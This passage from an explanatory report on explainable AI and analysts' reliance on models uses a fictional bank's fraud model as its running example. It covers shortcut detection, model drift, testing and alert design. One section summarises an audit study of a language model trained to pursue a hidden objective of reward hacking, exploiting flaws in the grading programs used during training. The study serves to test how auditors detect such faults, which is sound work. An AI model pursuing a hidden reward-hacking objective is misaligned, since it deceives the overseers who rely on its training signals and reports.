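In the X-ray studies, the researchers had good reason to look for shortcuts, because they knew that the images came from different collections and earlier work had found a pneumonia model that used text on X-rays. An analyst who receives a finished model may not have these kinds of clues.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would warn her. They added a shortcut to one class of training images, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they calculated a score:

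spurious score = images that switch to the class when the shortcut is added / images tested

The test used only images that the model had not already assigned to that class. A model counted as faulty if it had a score above 0.85, and as sound if its scores were below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

Saliency maps usually highlighted the tag when the images contained one and the user knew to look for it. But they often highlighted it for sound models too, which would be a false alarm. The maps did not reliably reveal the blur, even to someone looking for it.

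A user who doesn't suspect a shortcut may look only at images without it. For these images, Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely a faulty model's maps resembled a sound model's, on a scale where 1 means identical. For models that used the tag, three of the four methods gave similarities between 0.32 and 0.42, which is fairly weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. The maps did differ, but a user normally has no sound model to compare with, and couldn't tell from the difference what the fault was.

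*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task. If it is right, software might find warning signs in explanations that people overlook. That would help developers, but it would not mean that an analyst could find the fault by reading the explanations herself.

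Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), were:

| Information shown | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
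|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Importance of chosen concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the faulty model lower but did not reject it. Showing influential training images lowered the rating of the sound model just as much, so it did not help people tell the two apart. Only people who were warned and saw the importance of chosen concepts rejected the faulty model. That method measures how much a model depends on a concept the user specifies, such as stripes, so it can only test a suspicion someone already has.

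A fraud analyst may do better than these results suggest, because her screen shows each fact in words, and "payee's name in capitals" is easier to notice than a blurred background. However, the clinicians described earlier failed to overcome a biased model even when explanations highlighted its irrelevant reasons.

Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone explains a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses detectors that respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a detector can distinguish positive from negative X-rays, a model could do the same without learning anything about the disease. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a widely available COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three assembled by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control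 of Chest Radiographs* describes software that checks large collections of X-rays and selects some for people to review.

The bank could similarly check whether capital letters alone predict fraud in its training records. This would take minutes and wouldn't require explaining the model, but someone would first have to think of testing capital letters.

### When a model gets worse with time

A sound model can also become unreliable after deployment. Hughes and colleagues write that machine-learning models degrade over time in 91% of cases, as their input data become less like their training data. The figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), but that study supports a narrower claim.

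Vela and colleagues applied four standard types of model to 32 datasets, which gave 128 combinations. They trained each model on a year of data, tested it at various later dates, and measured:

relative error = average squared error at the later date / average squared error just after training

A value of 2 means the error has doubled. The researchers observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations but set no minimum size for it, so the figure doesn't show how many models became useless. Of the 32 datasets, 15 concerned flight delays at American airports, 11 concerned share prices, and the rest covered hospital waiting times and the weather. All the models predicted quantities, and none detected fraud, classified images or generated text. The 91% is therefore a good reason to check a model regularly, but not an estimate of how many intelligence or fraud models degrade.

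Vela and colleagues also disagree with Hughes and colleagues about the cause. They chose datasets without abrupt changes and found that two models could age very differently on the same data. One neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply. They conclude that changes in the data can trigger degradation but are only part of the explanation.

That conclusion needs qualifying, because a model that nobody retrains continues to give the same output for the same input. A lasting rise in its average error therefore means that the new cases differ from the old ones. The difference may be in how the inputs relate to the outcome, which a chart of the outcomes alone would not show. The study is most convincing as evidence that some models are much more sensitive to such changes than others, and that a model's error can rise even when the data look stable.

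Explanations can help an organisation notice changed data. Each month, the bank could calculate how much each feature contributes to the scores on average:

average contribution of feature j = (1/n) × Σ |φᵢⱼ|

Here φᵢⱼ is the SHAP value of feature j for transfer i, and n is the number of transfers that month. Suppose a new version of the bank's app stops recording the customer's device, and the model treats every missing device as a new one. The device's average contribution might double within a day. The bank would notice the change weeks before it knew which transfers were fraudulent. It could also monitor the raw data, but the contributions show which changes affect the model's output.

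This kind of monitoring can miss changes in fraud because SHAP values depend on the model and the facts of each transfer, not on whether the transfer turns out to be fraudulent. If criminals start sending money to payees the customer has used for years, the model will give those transfers low scores with unremarkable explanations, and the monthly averages may barely move. Detecting the change requires data on which transfers were fraudulent. Vela and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the model's errors as often as possible and alerting users when the errors become too large.

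If an organisation retrains its model regularly, it can also compare the explanations of successive versions. Vela and colleagues retrained a simple model of hospital waiting times on successive three-month periods. Depending on the period, a patient's age or sex could raise the predicted wait, lower it or make no difference. They suggest dropping features whose effects vary this much. It would be sensible for the bank to find out why an effect changed before dropping the feature, because a feature's effect may reverse when criminals change their methods.

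### Deception and disclosure

A robust fraud model has to withstand people who are trying to fool it. Its scores may be harder to manipulate than its explanations, so an analyst who sees a tiny change in a transfer produce a completely different explanation might wrongly conclude that the score is just as easy to manipulate.

Suppose a model rates the risk of a transfer's device at 0.61 and of its payee at 0.60, and uses the higher rating as the transfer's score. An explanation that measures how the score responds to a small change in each rating will name only the device. If the payee's rating rises to 0.62, the score rises only from 0.61 to 0.62, but the explanation will name only the payee.

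A model can also be fragile even when its explanations are stable. Suppose another model gives every transfer of £5,000 or more a score of 0.90 and every smaller one a score of 0.20. The same type of explanation will be identical for transfers of £4,000 and £4,999, yet a criminal could avoid an alert by sending a penny less than £5,000. An unstable explanation is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but an explanation's stability doesn't prove whether the model is robust. The instability may also come from the explanation method, since LIME can give different results for the same transfer when it samples different variants. To measure robustness, the bank has to change the facts of a transfer and see how the score changes.

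Disclosure creates a different problem, because criminals can use it too. *Importance of Interpretability*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that having more than two credit cards lowers his credit score. He gives up his third card, gets the loan and then orders a new card. His score has improved, but he is no more likely to repay. Molnar argues that people can game a model in this way only when its inputs are proxies for the causes of the outcome.

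By that argument, fraud models are especially exposed. A new payee is a sign of fraud rather than a cause, and criminals can change many such signs. Some are harder to fake than others, since a criminal can easily fill in a blank payment reference but can't quickly create ten years of normal account history. Explanations can therefore make a model more robust if developers use them to find the features that are easiest to fake and reduce the model's dependence on those features before criminals notice.

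The textbook makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how much disclosure helps fraudsters. Secrecy offers only limited protection, because criminals can learn from which of their payments succeed. Still, a bank has good reason to control who receives each kind of information. Its analysts need to know that the model misses more fraud on business accounts, but that information would be just as useful to a criminal. The bank could give analysts and independent testers the full details, and tell the public what the model is for and how the bank oversees it.

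### An audit for a hidden objective

A language model may have a fault that someone deliberately trained into it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to seek high ratings from the programs that grade its answers during training by exploiting supposed flaws in those programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing answers, and using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into components that people can interpret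 more easily. The exercise shows that deeper access can help auditors find a fault they don't already suspect. But it can't show how much access to the internals helped by itself, because there were only four teams and the successful ones also had the training data.

### What testing misses

An ordinary test runs the model on cases with known answers and counts its mistakes, so it can detect a failure even if nobody understands the cause. If the bank's model failed on new transfers because of the capital letters, a test on last month's transfers would reveal the problem even if no explanation mentioned capitals. A test also shows how common the mistakes are, while an explanation might point to an odd dependence that affects one transfer in a million.

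But a test can't reveal a shortcut that works equally well in the test data. DeGrave and colleagues found that even a test at new hospitals may not be enough to expose shortcuts. Their models used the patient's position in the picture, which was linked to COVID-19 in both the original and the Spanish images. Some of the models' performance on the Spanish images may therefore have come from shortcuts too.

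Averaging test results can also hide a problem. Comparing the two X-ray collections in the study by Kauffmann and colleagues would have revealed the 40% rate of false alarms, but that comparison requires a record of where each image came from. The explanation method needed no such record to reveal the model's dependence on writing in the images.

The two approaches work best together, with explanations suggesting what to test. For example, DeGrave and colleagues noticed the markers on their saliency maps and then swapped the markers. If the bank's analyst sees "payee's name in capitals" in an explanation, developers can change the capitals to ordinary letters in a thousand transfers and see how far the scores fall. This test also works on an opaque model because it needs only the model's outputs.

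If the bank could do only one of the two, it should choose regular tests on recent transfers, since it soon learns which ones were fraudulent. An intelligence service that seldom learns the true answer has less to test against. It has to depend more on specialists who examine the model's reasons, and on test cases altered in ways that should not affect the result, such as repainting a ship.

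## How should a recommendation be presented to an analyst?

Even a well-tested model can lead an analyst to a bad decision if its output reaches her too early or in a form she misreads. Designers can choose when she sees the output, how easily she can accept it, what it contains and how much detail it gives. Most safeguards take time, and a fraud analyst with two hundred alerts to clear has much less to spare than an intelligence analyst with a week for one assessment.

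### Should the analyst judge first?

An analyst who sees a score before she has read the case may anchor on it. One remedy is to hide the score until she has recorded her own judgement. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output alongside the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, then saw the output and could change their minds. The results were:

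| | AI's output from the start | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 s | 139 s |
| Images for which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only findings on which radiologists usually agree.

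Judging first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The AI alone was 94% accurate, better than either group, so following it less brought no overall gain. The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's advice, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed.

Radiologists who saw the output from the start had another advantage, in that they seem to have treated disagreement with the AI as a reason to check. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had judged first.

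The experiment was small, and the radiologists had only one image per animal and no medical history. Their speed also varied so much that the study could easily have missed a real slowdown. Fogliato and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which judging first slightly improved predictions and another in which it made no difference. In the apartment-price experiments described earlier, estimating first seems to have helped people correct the model's mistakes.

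At the fictional bank, hiding the score would not be enough, because a transfer's presence in the queue already shows that the machine or a rule flagged it. The bank would also have to mix in some unflagged transfers and shuffle the order. Doing this for a sample of cases would be sensible, and would also give the bank the first judgements it needs to measure appropriate reliance. An intelligence analyst can write down her initial view in a few minutes, which adds little time to an assessment that takes days.

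### Making acceptance less automatic

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to stop and think before deciding. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 online participants. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, right about the ingredient 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw these at once. Others first had to click a button, make their own choice or wait 30 seconds, depending on the version.

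Cognitive forcing prevented some, but far from all, of the harm from bad AI advice. When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion right away picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% with cognitive forcing and 49% without any AI. Forcing also reduced the share who accepted the AI's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%.

Across all questions, however, people were right about the ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. A bank would benefit from forcing only if following wrong advice cost it more than rejecting correct advice.

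Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex. They also rated them slightly lower for trust and preference, but those differences could have been due to chance. Better evidence for the trade-off is that people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A bank that chose its screen by asking analysts which one they preferred could therefore end up with the one that makes the machine's mistakes hardest to notice.

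The three forcing designs did not differ significantly in effect, but they take very different amounts of time. An analyst who handles 200 alerts a day would spend 100 minutes waiting if each alert required a 30-second wait, while a button takes one click per alert. The time saved favours the button, but the participants were members of the public, and a fraud analyst might soon click it without thinking.

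An interface can also require extra steps only for certain decisions. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding. That would make agreeing easier than disagreeing, which might increase automation bias. For large transfers, the bank could instead ask analysts for one sentence of reasons whether they accept or reject the recommendation.

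### Evidence for and against several hypotheses

All these designs end with a recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which does not have to make one. The machine may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the person chooses a hypothesis and asks the machine for the evidence for and against it.

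A bank analyst might consider three hypotheses about a transfer from a new phone: a criminal has taken over the account, a scammer has persuaded the real customer to pay, or the payment is honest. The new phone supports the first hypothesis but counts against the second, because a deceived customer would probably use her own phone. A single fraud score combines the two kinds of fraud, so the analyst can't see this difference.

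*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that presents positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses. It uses a measure called weight of evidence, whose usual definition is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. If new phones are three times as common among fraudulent transfers as among honest ones, a new phone has a weight of about +1.1 for fraud, using natural logarithms. If long-standing customers are half as common among fraudulent transfers as among honest ones, that has a weight of about −0.7. The weights add up to +0.4, which multiplies the odds of fraud by 1.5. Adding them is valid only if the two facts are independent both among fraudulent transfers and among honest ones.

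Tests of evaluative AI have had conflicting results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who saw evidence for each hypothesis had better Brier scores than people who saw a recommendation, and took about as long. They were also less likely to follow the model when it was wrong. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions, and its participants made little use of the evidence. The approach may depend on people being willing to read the evidence, and banks and intelligence services cannot assume that analysts will do so at the end of a shift.

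CISpaces is a similar tool designed with professional intelligence analysts. Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2022), in *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis*, illustrate it with a fictional city where people fall ill and a water pumping station explodes. Bacteria in the water might have reacted with chlorine and released an explosive gas, or someone might have planted a bomb containing toxic chemicals, which poisoned the water.

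The analyst drags reports into a diagram and links them to the claims they support or contradict. If a claim is based on a laboratory test, the software prompts her to ask whether the laboratory has the right expertise. It then works out which claims can be accepted together, and therefore which hypotheses remain plausible. It also records where each piece of information came from and how people have processed it.

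In evaluative AI, the analyst chooses a hypothesis and the machine supplies most of the evidence for it. With CISpaces, she builds the argument herself, which takes longer but leaves a record that colleagues can inspect and challenge. Such a record would help her meet the requirement that her work be auditable.

Toniolo and colleagues asked six expert analysts from Britain and the United States to evaluate CISpaces. The analysts generally agreed that it was relevant to their work and could improve it, but one thought that drawing the diagrams would increase the time required "tenfold". Several thought it best suited to long-term or complex problems, or to training. They only watched a ten-minute video and answered a questionnaire, so their answers are useful advice on design but not evidence that CISpaces improves anyone's conclusions.

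### A plain judgement first, with detail on request

The senior officials in the tabletop exercise run by Hughes and colleagues differed greatly in how much they knew about AI. Those with technical expertise led the discussion, and parts of it excluded the others. One participant knew so little about AI that they "didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend presenting assessments in layers. The assessment should make sense to a reader with no technical knowledge, while a technical annex describes the system's performance and limits for anyone who asks. They also propose short, optional expert briefings immediately before high-stakes meetings. The exercise shows why officials might want a layered report, but the researchers didn't compare one with an ordinary report, so the recommendation rests partly on judgement.

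Layers should help analysts too, since extra explanations slowed the fraud analysts in the experiments described earlier. Deciding what to leave out of the first layer is difficult. Some analysts will never open the second, so any warning that could change the decision belongs in the first. If the bank's model often misses fraud on business accounts, the screen for a business payment should show a warning about this immediately and keep the full table of error rates behind a button.

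### Training analysts to question the output

No screen can include everything an analyst needs to know about a model. Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, argues that intelligence analysts need to know how to question AI outputs, but not how to build or operate the tools. This is a preprint essay that nobody has peer-reviewed, and it presents an argument with no new data. Ellison wants analysts to be able to answer three sets of questions:

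- What is the tool designed to find out, and is that what the decision-maker needs to know?
- What data did the developers use to train it, and do they resemble the data in this case?
- What does the output represent, such as a description, an estimate or a cause, and what are its limits?

At the bank, the second question would make an analyst cautious about using a model trained on domestic payments to judge an overseas one.

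Ellison also separates AI-facilitated outputs, which analysts could have produced themselves given enough time, from AI-generated ones, which they could not. If software transcribes a thousand intercepted calls, an analyst can check twenty by ear. If the software finds a pattern in ten years of shipping data that no person could have found, she can't check it that way, so she needs more training to evaluate it. Many tools produce both kinds of output, so the distinction is most useful for deciding how to check each part.

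The argument is sensible, but a course might increase analysts' confidence more than their skill. The aircraft survey described earlier also suggested this risk. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research suggesting that prompts at the time of a decision improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand.

The experiment by Li and Steyvers described earlier provides better support for practice with immediate feedback. Hughes and colleagues recommend letting analysts experiment with models in simulations. A bank could use past transfers for this, including some that its model got wrong, and show the analyst the true outcome after each decision.

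### One alert, rewritten

Suppose the bank's present screen says only "High risk, 0.8". As calculated earlier, the correct probability is about 4%. The transfer came from a phone the customer had never used before. A better alert might read as follows, with the remaining details invented:

| Line | Text of the alert | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | About 4 in 100 transfers with this score are fraudulent. | Calculation and some evidence |
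| Already counted | This figure includes the new phone, payee, amount and time. It does not include the customer's calls or messages. | Calculation; wording is **judgement** |
| Main reasons | For fraud: new phone, new payee. Against: customer for 12 years. | **Judgement** |
| What would change it | With a phone she had used before, the figure would be about 1 in 100. Ask her whether this phone is hers. | **Judgement**, with indirect evidence |
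| Record | Of the last 500 transfers with similar scores, 21 were fraudulent. Updated 1 October. | Some evidence; wording is **judgement** |

**Probability.** The corrected figure reverses the likely decision because it is below the threshold of about 9% calculated earlier. The bank should release this transfer unless the analyst has other evidence. The new alert also drops the label "high risk", because labels can influence people more than the numbers behind them. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of findings when the AI's confidence was just below the 60% threshold and 48% when it was just above. Writing "4 in 100" instead of 0.04 is a matter of judgement.

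**Already counted.** An analyst who counted the new phone again would raise her estimate to about 11% and hold the payment, so this line could change her decision. One analyst who evaluated CISpaces described a similar problem, in which several reports of the same information look like separate evidence. But in the census experiment described earlier, telling people that a model had left out a fact did not clearly help them use it, so the bank should test whether its analysts understand the line.

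**Main reasons.** This line has the weakest support. Lists of features did not significantly improve the fraud analysts' decisions and sometimes slowed them down, so the alert gives only three facts. One of them is evidence against fraud, as evaluative AI would suggest, but tests of that approach have had conflicting results and are not enough to justify the line by themselves.

Under **What would change it**, the analyst reads that this model would have given a score of 0.5, which corresponds to 1% after correction, if the phone had been known. This points her to a fact she can check easily, in line with the verification account, but the evidence for this approach is indirect because it comes from tasks such as mazes. If the customer says the phone is hers, that does not prove the transfer is honest, because a swindler may have persuaded her to pay.

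**Record.** Some officials in the exercise run by Hughes and colleagues asked about the system's past use. The record also lets the analyst check the first line. With 21 frauds in 500 transfers, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 6%, still below the 9% at which the bank should hold a payment. The count has to include transfers that nobody investigated at the time, or the bank will probably overstate the rate. The record also has to be recent and accurate, because a misleading one could increase reliance on wrong advice, as the experiment with West Point cadets suggested.

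A button could open the full list of contributions to the score, the error rates for different accounts and the model card. If the new alert took 15 seconds longer to read than the old one, reading 200 alerts a day would take an extra 50 minutes. If that is too much, the bank should cut the main reasons first, since the line below them already gives the fact most worth checking.
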